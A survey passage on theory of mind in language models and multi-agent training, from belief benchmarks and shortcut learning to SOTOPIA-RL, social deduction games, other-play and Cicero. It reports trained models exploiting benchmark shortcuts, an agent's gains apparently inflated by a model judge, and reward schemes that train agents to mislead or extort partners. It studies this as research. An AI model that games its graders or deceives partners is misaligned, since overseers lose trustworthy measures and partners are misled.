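- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, she should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and he knows that she knows he is a surgeon.
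- If neither knows, the researchers expect "bicycle", because it has nothing to do with either profession.

Of the 14 models tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost perfectly in the first two conditions. In the second, with most of the other models, both players chose the expected word in only about 20% to 30% of games, compared with about 6% if both chose at random. The player who knew more usually caused the failure by choosing the word for her own profession or the shared one. In the third condition, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Gemini also struggled without that instruction.

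The models' written reasoning contained two kinds of mistake. Often a model lost track of who knew what, for instance by assuming that its partner knew its profession. This is a failure of literal theory of mind. In many other games, both players described the situation correctly but still chose different words, which is a failure of functional theory of mind.

The third condition may be a poor test, because the word list contains clues. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" might guess that her partner works in medicine, and that he will make a similar guess about her. "Stitches" would then be a sensible choice, but the researchers count only "bicycle" as the expected answer. They did not test people, so it is unknown which word people would choose.

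The test also used only ten sets of professions and words. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best player, wrote them and judged the models' reasoning, so its associations, such as which word suits a tailor, were bound to match those built into the test. Each model played only with a copy of itself, so the results provide little evidence about how it would coordinate with a different model or a person.

### Planning, memory or social reasoning

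Acting would be harder than answering even for a model that used its beliefs perfectly, because a task usually depends on several judgements and one mistake can make the whole task fail, as with FANToM's strict score. This could explain some of the gap in tests that compare whole tasks with single questions. Slater and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring every answer to be right, and three of their four strongest models still did far better at answering than at acting.

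Some of the remaining gap seems to come from weak planning. Llama 3 chose badly even when told its partner's move. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, models did worse as the number of goals increased, but the newer models did no worse on beliefs about beliefs than on beliefs about objects. More goals mean more steps to put in order, whereas beliefs about beliefs mainly test how well a model reasons about minds. Similarly, the household tasks were difficult at every depth of nested knowledge.

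Memory is harder to separate from planning, since more goals also mean more to remember. Riemer and colleagues suspect that models have trouble reasoning over the long record of a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama 3 did much better when they removed either the record or the payoffs than when it had both. But having the model summarise this material before choosing helped only in some cases, and no version matched the table-based learner. Length is therefore probably not the only problem, unless the summaries were poor.

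There is also direct evidence of weak social reasoning, mainly from the word game, where models confused what they knew with what their partners knew. The agent that kept the cabinet number to itself may have made a similar mistake, or it may have realised that its partners lacked the number and put off telling them. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed their rule against private instructions that explain how to coordinate, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. So working out whom to tell, and when, is a real part of the difficulty. But such instructions spare an agent from having to plan as well as from having to think about its partners.

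The check with all secrets shared has the same limitation. It shows that a team can do the physical work, but it also removes the need to search for information, save messages and send them in time. A better control would keep those demands but replace the partners with a machine. In the kitchen, for example, the machine could put the picture frame on whichever cabinet number it had received by turn 6, or on cabinet 40 if it had received none. The agent would have read this rule and would have to send the same message by the same deadline. If models missed the deadline just as often with the machine, the failures would be due to planning. If they did much better, the difficulty would be in anticipating what a partner who lacks the number will do.

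## Training language models through games, dialogues and belief puzzles

If language models have trouble inferring beliefs and acting on them, one remedy is to train them to do it. Researchers have rewarded models for answering belief questions correctly or for how well they do in conversations and games with other agents. Scores on the trained task usually rise with either method. The model may be reasoning better about other people, or it may have learned a quirk of the task. Out-of-distribution tests, whose items differ in kind from the training data, help distinguish between these explanations.

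### How verifiable rewards work

One step of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards goes roughly as follows:

1. The model reads a story and a question and writes several answers, each with its own reasoning. The answers differ because the model draws each word at random according to its probabilities.
2. A program finds the final answer in each response and compares it with the answer key. A correct answer earns a reward.
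3. The training procedure compares each response with the average for the group. It makes the words of better responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely.

If *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *i* and *r̄* is the group's average, the simplest measure of how good a response was is its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

Suppose two of eight responses are correct and each correct one earns 1 point. The average is 0.25, so the advantage is 0.75 for a correct response and −0.25 for a wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore strengthens solutions the model already finds some of the time. This fits de Haan and colleagues' conclusion that such training mainly makes models more reliable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, also rescales the advantages and limits how much one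 update can change the model.

Developers usually add a small reward for formatting the reasoning and the answer correctly, but the program does not check the reasoning. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the response works out who saw what or relies on incoherent reasoning.

### A large gain that did not transfer

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. They trained seven models, using three sets of questions (FANToM, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM) alone and in every combination. FANToM contains conversations that people join and leave. In Hi-ToM, a program fills in templates about characters who enter a room, move an object and leave. ExploreToM's stories come from a program that searches for plots that are difficult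 for language models.

They kept a fourth set, OpenToM, for testing. It has longer stories written by a language model, with questions about where a character thinks an object is, or how full or accessible the character thinks its container has become. They also held back FANToM's list questions, which require naming everyone who knows a fact. The FANToM questions they used for training all had two options.

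| Test | Untrained | Trained on this set alone | Trained only on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM, two options | 27.0% | 91.5% | 14.5% to 24.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 44.4% | 82.9% | 37.1% to 42.5% |
| ExploreToM | 57.5% | 85.1% | 54.4% to 59.5% |
| OpenToM | 59.2% | – | 56.9% to 61.8% |
| FANToM, lists | 43.0% | – | 40.9% to 45.9% |

The OpenToM test had 600 questions, so a score near 59% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. All seven trained models scored within that margin of the untrained one. A small improvement could have gone undetected, but not one close to the 64-point gain on FANToM.

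The list questions are a more direct test because they use the same conversations and depend on the same facts about who heard what. The model trained only on FANToM scored 40.9% on them, slightly below the untrained model. The original gain is also less impressive than it looks. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the untrained model, at 27.0%, tended to choose the wrong kind of answer. Training could have raised its score a lot just by reversing that tendency. Sarangi and Salam added true-belief and factual questions to the training set to discourage such shortcuts.

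### Why the hardest questions became the easiest

The clearest sign that models were using a trick came from Hi-ToM, a benchmark with questions about first-order to fourth-order beliefs. A fourth-order question asks where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks a tangerine is. Sarangi and Salam trained separate models on questions of different orders.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
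|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model in the last row did best on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training data, and worst on first-order ones. Someone who works through nested beliefs one at a time has more chances to make a mistake as the nesting gets deeper. If a model got each layer right 73.3% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four right in 0.733⁴ ≈ 29% of cases. The model's score of 94.2% suggests that it found the answers some other way. It is even harder to explain the results of the model trained only on fourth-order questions as reasoning about minds, since its accuracy on first-order questions fell by almost half.

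A year later, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a rule that explains much of this. The rule answers a Hi-ToM question with the object's location when the first person named left the room. Suppose a letter is in a drawer when Bob leaves, and Ann then moves it to a shelf and leaves too. The right answer to "Where does Ann think Bob thinks the letter is?" is the drawer, but the rule gives the shelf because it doesn't consider when Bob left. Hi-ToM's templates evidently produce few stories where this matters. The rule correctly answers 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions, so a model that relied on it would do worse on the lower-order questions, which should be easier.

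A model following the rule would still get most first-order questions right, so the model whose accuracy on them fell to 35.0% must have learned some other pattern.

### A more favourable study

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, had reported much better results with a similar method. The study is also known as ToM-RL, the name of its code release. They trained five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. Properly formatted responses earned 3 points if correct and lost 1 if wrong, while badly formatted ones lost 3.

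The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version built to read very long texts, improved from 17.8% to 94.5% on fourth-order questions, though it was trained only on questions up to third order. GPT-4o scored 46.2%. The trained model also improved from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi, a set of Sally-Anne-style stories that was not in its training data.

In both studies, models answered fourth-order questions almost perfectly. Sarangi and Salam took this as evidence that the models had learned a trick. Lu and colleagues described it as successful generalisation, although they too doubted that the tests require reasoning about minds. The studies disagree more sharply on unfamiliar tests, where Lu and colleagues found a gain of 26 points on ToMi and Sarangi and Salam found none on OpenToM.

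Much of the conflict probably comes from the choice of test. ToMi, like Hi-ToM, uses scripted stories about people moving objects between containers, while OpenToM has longer stories and asks about more than location. Zhong and colleagues also found that two rules answer 75% of ToMi questions without tracking anyone's beliefs. Under these rules, the answer is the last container if the question contains "really" or "now", and the first if it asks about the beginning. Lu and colleagues' standard 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.0% after training. For ExploreToM, three equally simple rules reach 91%, and their models scored between 90% and 93%. Similar scores do not prove that the models used these rules, but the rules could account for almost all of the models' performance.

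Lu and colleagues gave two further reasons for doubt. The first, which they call reasoning collapse, was that their models with 3 billion parameters or fewer became more accurate while writing much shorter reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 88.4% on average while its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The smallest models often just repeated the answer where the reasoning should have been.

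The second was that ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to output the correct answer without reasoning, did about as well. The standard 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way scored 94.0% on fourth-order questions and 80.9% on ToMi. But unlike reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning reduced the models' scores on a mathematics test almost to zero.

The best model's reasoning did look better after training. When Lu and colleagues gave this reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, its fourth-order accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. With the concluding sentence removed, accuracy still rose to 77.3%, so the reasoning contained useful information beyond the answer. But that information may not have been about minds, because clear instructions for applying a shortcut would also help GPT-4o-mini.

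### Training on questions without known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues searched for shortcuts before training any models. They asked a language model to propose rules that might answer the questions without reasoning about minds, turned each rule into a short program, and tested it on questions that had not been used to devise it. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured whether features such as an option's length or its overlap with the story predicted the correct answer. Four of the eight question sets they examined had serious shortcuts: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. These include all three sets that Sarangi and Salam trained their models on and both sets that Lu and colleagues used.

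Training on a flawed dataset could lower a model's score on other tests. After reinforcement learning on ExploreToM, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 62.0% to 94.3% on ExploreToM but fell from 43.6% to 35.3% on Hi-ToM. Supervised fine-tuning had nearly the same effect, so the drop was due mainly to the data.

The results were better on OpenToM, where the search had found no shortcuts. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised the model's score from 46.4% to 89.1%, compared with 83.1% for supervised fine-tuning and 78.7% for reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When Zhong and colleagues trained a model only on first-order questions, it scored 95.0% on those and 74.3% on second-order questions, up from 45.7% before training. Second-order questions remained harder here, as we would expect from a model that reasons through each layer of belief.

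They also made small changes to the stories that reversed the correct answer, for instance by turning "like" into "dislike". Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.2% after reinforcement learning and from 83.1% to 66.0% after supervised fine-tuning. From two such scores one can work out the smallest possible share of originally correct answers that the model also got right after the change:

(accuracy before + accuracy after − 1) / accuracy before

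For reinforcement learning this is (0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891 ≈ 79%, and for supervised fine-tuning it is 59%. A model that ignored the changed word and repeated its first answer would get one of the two answers wrong in every such pair, so most of the reinforcement learning model's answers must depend on the words that matter.

Transfer to other sets was more modest. The model trained on OpenToM improved from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a set of conversations with no known shortcuts, while supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 56.8%. It also gained 9 points on ExploreToM, but that gain is weak evidence because simple rules do so well on the test. Zhong and colleagues have good evidence that training on better questions produces a more robust skill within one set, but the 2.9-point gain on ToMATO is weak evidence of a general ability to reason about minds.

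These experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about what larger models would learn. They also measured only literal theory of mind. To help models apply the beliefs they infer, *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) proposes training them to write short rules for each story, for example that if Noor believes a pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. The training would reward a model for connecting what someone sees, believes and does.

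### Rewards for conversation

Real conversations rarely have a single correct answer to grade against. SOTOPIA, an environment introduced in 2023, simulates conversations between two characters with private goals, such as striking a bargain or repairing a friendship. Afterwards, a language model grades each character on how far it achieved its goal, out of 10, and on six other criteria, including whether it was believable, kept its secrets and preserved the relationship.

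A single grade for the whole conversation is a poor guide to which remarks helped. A character may make a clumsy opening offer and still get a good deal because the other one was generous. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, therefore had a language model read the finished conversation and judge how much each remark contributed. If *G* is the grade and *c*ₜ is the contribution of remark *t*, between 0 and 1, the remark's reward is

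*r*ₜ = *G* × *c*ₜ

A remark with a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation graded 8 receives 4 points. The researchers calculated these rewards for achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge, put them on a common scale and averaged them. They then trained a second network to predict the averaged reward from the conversation so far, because the rest of the conversation does not yet exist during training. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, first learned to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o and then practised against itself, using the second network's predictions as rewards.

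On SOTOPIA's hardest scenarios, with GPT-4o as its partner, the agent averaged 7.17 for achieving its goals, compared with 6.97 when GPT-4o took its place. On the full set, the agent scored 8.31, slightly above GPT-4o's 8.19 and below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8.42. Training improved on imitation only when the language model judged each remark after seeing what came next.

### When a model gives the grades

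GPT-4o supplied the conversations that Yu and colleagues' agent first imitated, and it also graded the results. An agent trained on a language model's judgements can raise its score by achieving more or by learning what the judge scores highly. If the judge tends to accept a character's claim that everyone is satisfied, training will reward such claims even when they are false. Training on the approval of human users carries a similar risk.

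Yu and colleagues tested for this problem by replacing the partner with five different models and the judge with five others. The agent's advantage persisted, so they concluded that it had not exploited the grading. Their human ratings give some reason to doubt that conclusion. The table shows average scores for achieving goals on the hard scenarios.

| Training method | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating |
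|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goals, relationships and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Replacing the earlier method with the goals-only reward raised the score by similar amounts, 0.39 when people judged and 0.37 when GPT-4o did. Moving to the combined reward added another 0.60 in GPT-4o's scores but only 0.09 in people's. The total gain was 0.97 in GPT-4o's scores and 0.48 in people's, about half as much.

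Human ratings are noisy, so the true second gain may be larger than 0.09. Human and GPT-4o ratings were also more closely correlated for the final agent's conversations (0.87) than for the earlier method's (0.67). But the correlation would be just as high if GPT-4o rated every conversation two points too generously. Using other language models as judges only partly solves this problem, because they may share the same biases. The agent did become better at pursuing its goals, but the model-graded score probably exaggerates the improvement.

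Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. An agent rewarded for achieving its goals may therefore learn to mislead its partner, even if the judge is accurate. Doing this well takes some skill at predicting what the partner will believe.

### Finding the traitor

Social deduction games offer a reward that is harder to exploit. Some players have a secret role, and the others must identify them through discussion. The game's program stores everyone's role, so it can check whether a player's guess is correct. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used such a game to train models with separate rewards for listening and speaking.

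Training can reward listening much as it rewards solving a belief puzzle, by checking whether the player draws the right conclusion from the discussion. A reward for speaking has to measure how a message affects the other players. For example, if they gave the real traitor a 30% chance of being guilty before a message and 50% after it, the speaker could earn credit for the 20-point rise. This fairly directly rewards changing others' beliefs, an ability few written tests measure. It encourages innocent players to offer honest and persuasive evidence, but the corresponding reward for the traitor, who wants the others to believe something false, encourages deception.

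*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also separates reading other players from influencing them. Its game environment, the AgentEvolver Game Arena, records both what players can see and what is hidden from them, and it can assign rewards for a whole game to particular players, roles or sides. Separate rewards avoid giving a silent player the same credit as a teammate who exposed the traitor, which would happen if only the winning side were rewarded. They also make it possible to see whether a model won by understanding the other players or by persuading them.

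### Playing against itself

A simpler option is to reward only winning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play both sides of three games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn Poker, a tiny form of poker with hidden cards. The model received a reward only at the end of each game, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The opponent was the same model, so it improved as fast as the player did.

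One side of a game often has an advantage. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues kept a running average *b* of the reward for each role in each game and subtracted it from the result:

*A* = *R* − *b*

If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4 points, a draw counts as −0.4 for that player and +0.4 for the opponent. Without this correction, the models stopped writing any reasoning after about 200 training steps, much as Lu and colleagues' smallest models did.

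The transfer tests were eight sets of questions, mainly in mathematics and science. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although its training had included no such questions. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues identified habits in the models' written reasoning that seem to carry over from games to mathematics, such as going through cases one by one and calculating expected values. Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points, so part of Qwen's larger gain may come from getting a model without that earlier training to use abilities it already had.

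None of the eight sets tests theory of mind, so SPIRAL shows that playing games can improve reasoning in general but leaves open whether it improves reasoning about other people. The games require little of that kind of reasoning. A poker player can protect herself against any opponent by bluffing at a fixed rate, just as random play can't be beaten on average in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Training on Kuhn Poker alone produced an average of 43.4%, and adding the negotiation game and noughts and crosses raised it by about one point. An agent that always plays against itself also has no reason to learn how players differ, and may settle into conventions that no one else shares.

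### Learning to size up a partner

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) made differences between partners central to the training. Their agents were small networks, not language models, and they played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each player therefore earns 1 point a round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 2.

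Half the time, an agent played another learning agent. Otherwise it played a simple program with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which it was playing. To do well, it had to work out its partner's strategy from the moves so far and adjust before the 100 rounds ended. The agent's network did not change during a game, so it adjusted only by responding to the record of play, which is called in-context learning.

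The main training method resembles that of a language model. A network first learns to predict the next move, observation and reward in recorded games, including the agent's own moves. The agent then uses the network to simulate what would follow each of its possible moves and chooses by the rule

π(*a* | *h*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *h*) × exp(β*Q*(*h*, *a*))

Here *p* is the predicted probability of move *a* after the history *h*, *Q* is the average reward in the simulations, and β sets how strongly reward affects the choice. The network then trains on the new games to predict the improved play, and the process repeats.

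Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with one another. When agents instead trained only against another learner, or were told at the start whom they were playing, they ended up defecting against each other. Both changes removed the need to work out the partner's strategy, so cooperation seems to have depended on that need. Weis and colleagues explained the cooperation in three stages.

An agent trained only against the random programs learned to find the best response to each of them within a game. This ability also made it exploitable, because a partner can choose a strategy that makes generosity the best response. Suppose a partner always defects after you defect, and cooperates 60% of the time after you cooperate. You lose 1 point by cooperating and gain an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points in the next round, so your best response is to cooperate every time. You earn about 0.2 points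 a round and your partner earns 1.4. Game theorists call this extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze the first agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it.

In the last stage, two extorting agents played each other. Each made its cooperation depend on the other's, so each did better by cooperating more. Both adapted towards cooperation within a game, and training across many games reinforced the change. In the full experiment, the random programs kept the agents adaptable, while the other learners led them to shift from extortion to cooperation.

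This is functional theory of mind in Riemer and colleagues' behavioural sense. But the agents infer a strategy, not beliefs or desires, which the random programs don't have. Cooperation was also less stable under a more standard form of reinforcement learning. Agents in the full mixture still learned to cooperate, but pairs of extorting agents sometimes moved towards cooperation and later returned to defecting.

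Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could make language models cooperate, because these models also adapt to the text they are given and have learned from many kinds of behaviour. The researchers have not tested this. Language models could also make promises and threats, and lie about their intentions, which players cannot do in a game with two moves.

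## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners and behaving in groups

An agent that learns by self-play, as the language model in SPIRAL did, only meets players who behave as it does. This works well when one player's gain is the other's loss. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) notes that in finite, balanced two-player games of this kind, some forms of self-play converge to a policy that no opponent can beat on average. Self-play has no such guarantee when players need to cooperate.

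Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to show how another player's mistakes affect an agent differently in competition and cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a move that earns it 3 points if its opponent replies well, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a move that earns 8 points if its partner replies well, but the partner blunders and they get 1, the worst possible result. A partner who doesn't blunder can still cause trouble by doing things differently. Cooperating successfully with a partner never met in training is called zero-shot coordination.

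### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game to explain the problem. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose different levers, they get nothing. If they choose the same lever, they get 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

A pair that trains together by self-play will settle on one of the nine, say the fourth, because a match there scores 1 rather than 0.9. The other eight are equally good, so a second pair, training separately, might settle on the seventh. Each pair scores 1 with its own training partner. If the pairs then swap partners, the new partners match only if both pairs settled on the same lever. The chance of this is 1/9, so they score about 0.11 on average.

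Two strangers who both choose the tenth lever earn 0.9. It is the only lever they can both single out, because the other nine are interchangeable. It would still be their best choice if it paid only 0.2, but agents trained through self-play to get the highest score would never choose it. The tenth lever resembles a Schelling point, except that it stands out because of its payoff rather than anything the players know about each other. Hu and colleagues assume that the levers have no labels or positions, so the players can't agree on the leftmost lever, as people might.

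Their remedy, other-play, changes what self-play rewards. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

E_φ [ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, *J* is their expected score together, φ is a random renaming of things that are interchangeable in the game, and E_φ is the average over all such renamings. If the policy is "pull the fourth lever", the partner's fourth lever may be any of the nine, so the average score is 0.11. The tenth lever is never swapped with the others because it pays a different amount, so a policy of pulling it still earns 0.9.

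### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other the colours or numbers of cards, and try to play the cards of each of the five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, players benefit from conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning.

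Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, then compared how well each agent played with its training partner and with the other eleven agents. During training, some agents also had to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
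| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first row shows the same problem as the lever game, on a larger scale. One self-play agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles their names separately for each player, which breaks any convention that depends on a particular colour. Other-play doesn't remove every private convention, though. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are named.

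Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% for teams with the self-play agent. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so playing well with similarly trained agents did not mean that it could play well with people.

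Other-play works only if someone has already listed what is interchangeable. *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that in a cooking game, this list depends on the kitchen's layout. Up and down are interchangeable in a symmetrical kitchen but not in others. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a two-stage lever game to show that other-play can have several incompatible solutions, so separately trained agents need a further rule for choosing between them.

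### Cooking with people

In Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it. Each serving earns the team 20 points. The game tests whether an agent can adjust to a partner's plans and habits, but not whether it can track false beliefs, because both cooks can see the whole kitchen.

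The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, with about 16 games in each, and trained a clone of a human cook on part of the recordings. They then trained a reinforcement learning agent to play with this clone. The clone was a crude substitute for a person because, like other cloned policies, it could reach situations its recordings did not cover. It also sometimes got stuck repeating the same move, so the researchers added a rule that made it take a random step.

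Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Over all five, it scored significantly higher than an agent trained by self-play (*p* = 0.01) and one from a population of agents that had trained together (*p* < 0.01).

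The rival agents failed to adapt when people played differently from them. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for the person to serve from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents that had settled on walking clockwise kept colliding with people coming the other way until the people gave up. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the performance gap between the agents was smaller with real people than with a simulated person.

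Carroll and colleagues also considered whether training with a clone helped because the clone behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so the agent trained with it had to cope with a wider range of situations. If so, the clone's resemblance to people might not matter. They thought this unlikely because the population of agents should also have provided variety but did not help. However, agents that train together tend to end up playing the same way, so that population may not have been very varied.

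### Training with a varied population

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested whether a more varied population would be enough. In the first stage of their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. In the second stage, they trained a new agent to play with all 96 saved versions. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

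The less skilled versions were essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered when the new agent played with unfamiliar partners.

| Partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with final versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent that has practised only with experts has never needed to do a partner's share of the work, which probably explains the 1.0 in the last row. Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks as well did not improve results further.

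In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams delivered more soups on average with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any other, including one trained with a human clone (*p* < 0.001 in each case), and people also preferred it as a partner. In kitchens with two pots, it favoured one only slightly, as people do, whereas all the other agents strongly favoured one.

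This result makes the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely much more plausible. The agent trained without human data did better, even when partnered with a human clone, than the agent trained with such a clone. Human data may still be useful, because Strouse and colleagues compared 96 varied partners with a single clone trained on half of only five recorded games per kitchen. They suggest combining the two approaches.

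It is also unclear how much the agent learned about its partners. Its network had a memory, so it could have inferred what kind of cook it was paired with and adjusted. But a policy that treated all partners alike, stepping aside when one approached and using whichever pot was free, might also have scored well.

The 32 partners differed in their habits and skill, but all wanted to deliver as many soups as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human partner who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes for a tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions anyway, and the mixed soup is worth nothing. In the terms of inverse planning, the agent has learned that partners may pursue a goal in different ways, but not that they may have different goals. The paper therefore proposes adding partners with a range of preferences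 to the population, including preferences that lower the score.

### How Cicero stayed close to human play

Another way to make an agent compatible with people is to limit how far its play differs from theirs. Meta's researchers used this approach for Cicero, an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for a majority of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate in private, with no binding promises, and then all move at once. A unit can support another player's attack, so players who cannot find allies do badly.

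*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that an earlier agent, DORA, trained through self-play without human data, was better than any human at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game it played poorly with agents other than itself, even though players could not negotiate. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute such failures to a policy that doesn't fit the norms and expectations of possible human allies.

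Cicero's planning is based on a method called piKL, from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Let τ be a policy trained to imitate people, and let *u*(π) be the expected gain from playing policy π. The planner looks for the π that maximises

*u*(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ)

The second term is a penalty for playing differently from people. The KL divergence measures the distance between two policies:

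KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) log [π(*a*) / τ(*a*)]

It is zero when the policies are identical, and it becomes very large when π often chooses an action that people almost never take. The number λ sets how much this distance costs. If the other players' policies are fixed and *u*(*a*) is the gain from action *a*, the best policy is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*u*(*a*)/λ)

This has the same form as the rule that Weis and colleagues' agents used in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it starts from human play instead of the agent's own past play.

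If people attack in 10% of cases like this one and defend in the other 90%, and attacking is worth 1 point more, the agent with λ = 1 attacks 23% of the time. With λ = 0.2, it gives the gain more weight and attacks 94% of the time. If only one person in 10,000 would attack, the agent with λ = 0.2 would attack only 1.5% of the time for the same gain. The agent will therefore seldom surprise an ally who expects ordinary human play with a move that only a machine would make.

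The same formula helps predict other players. A strong human player chooses good moves more often than an average one, so a policy somewhat better than τ may predict that player more accurately than τ. Meta (2022), in its own account of Cicero, reports that piKL modelled human play better than imitation alone and also played better. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies this idea to Hanabi, using a range of λ values to represent people of different skill levels. The penalty is always relative to the same human-imitating policy. If the researchers had updated that policy as the agent learned, it could have moved away from human conventions through many small improvements.

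### Cicero's messages and results

Cicero also had to talk to the other players, which it did with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters trained on 40,408 online games containing almost 13 million messages. Imitating these messages alone would not have tied what the model wrote to Cicero's plans, so the planner gave it an "intent", meaning the moves planned for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. If the intent was for Italy to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, the message might be a request for Austria's support there. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the intent or strategically unwise.

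Experts rated the language model's unfiltered messages from 126 situations. When the model had no information about the board or the plan, 76% of its messages agreed with the planned moves, and experts considered 21% particularly good. When it had information about both, these shares rose to 93% and 37%.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league under an anonymous account and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

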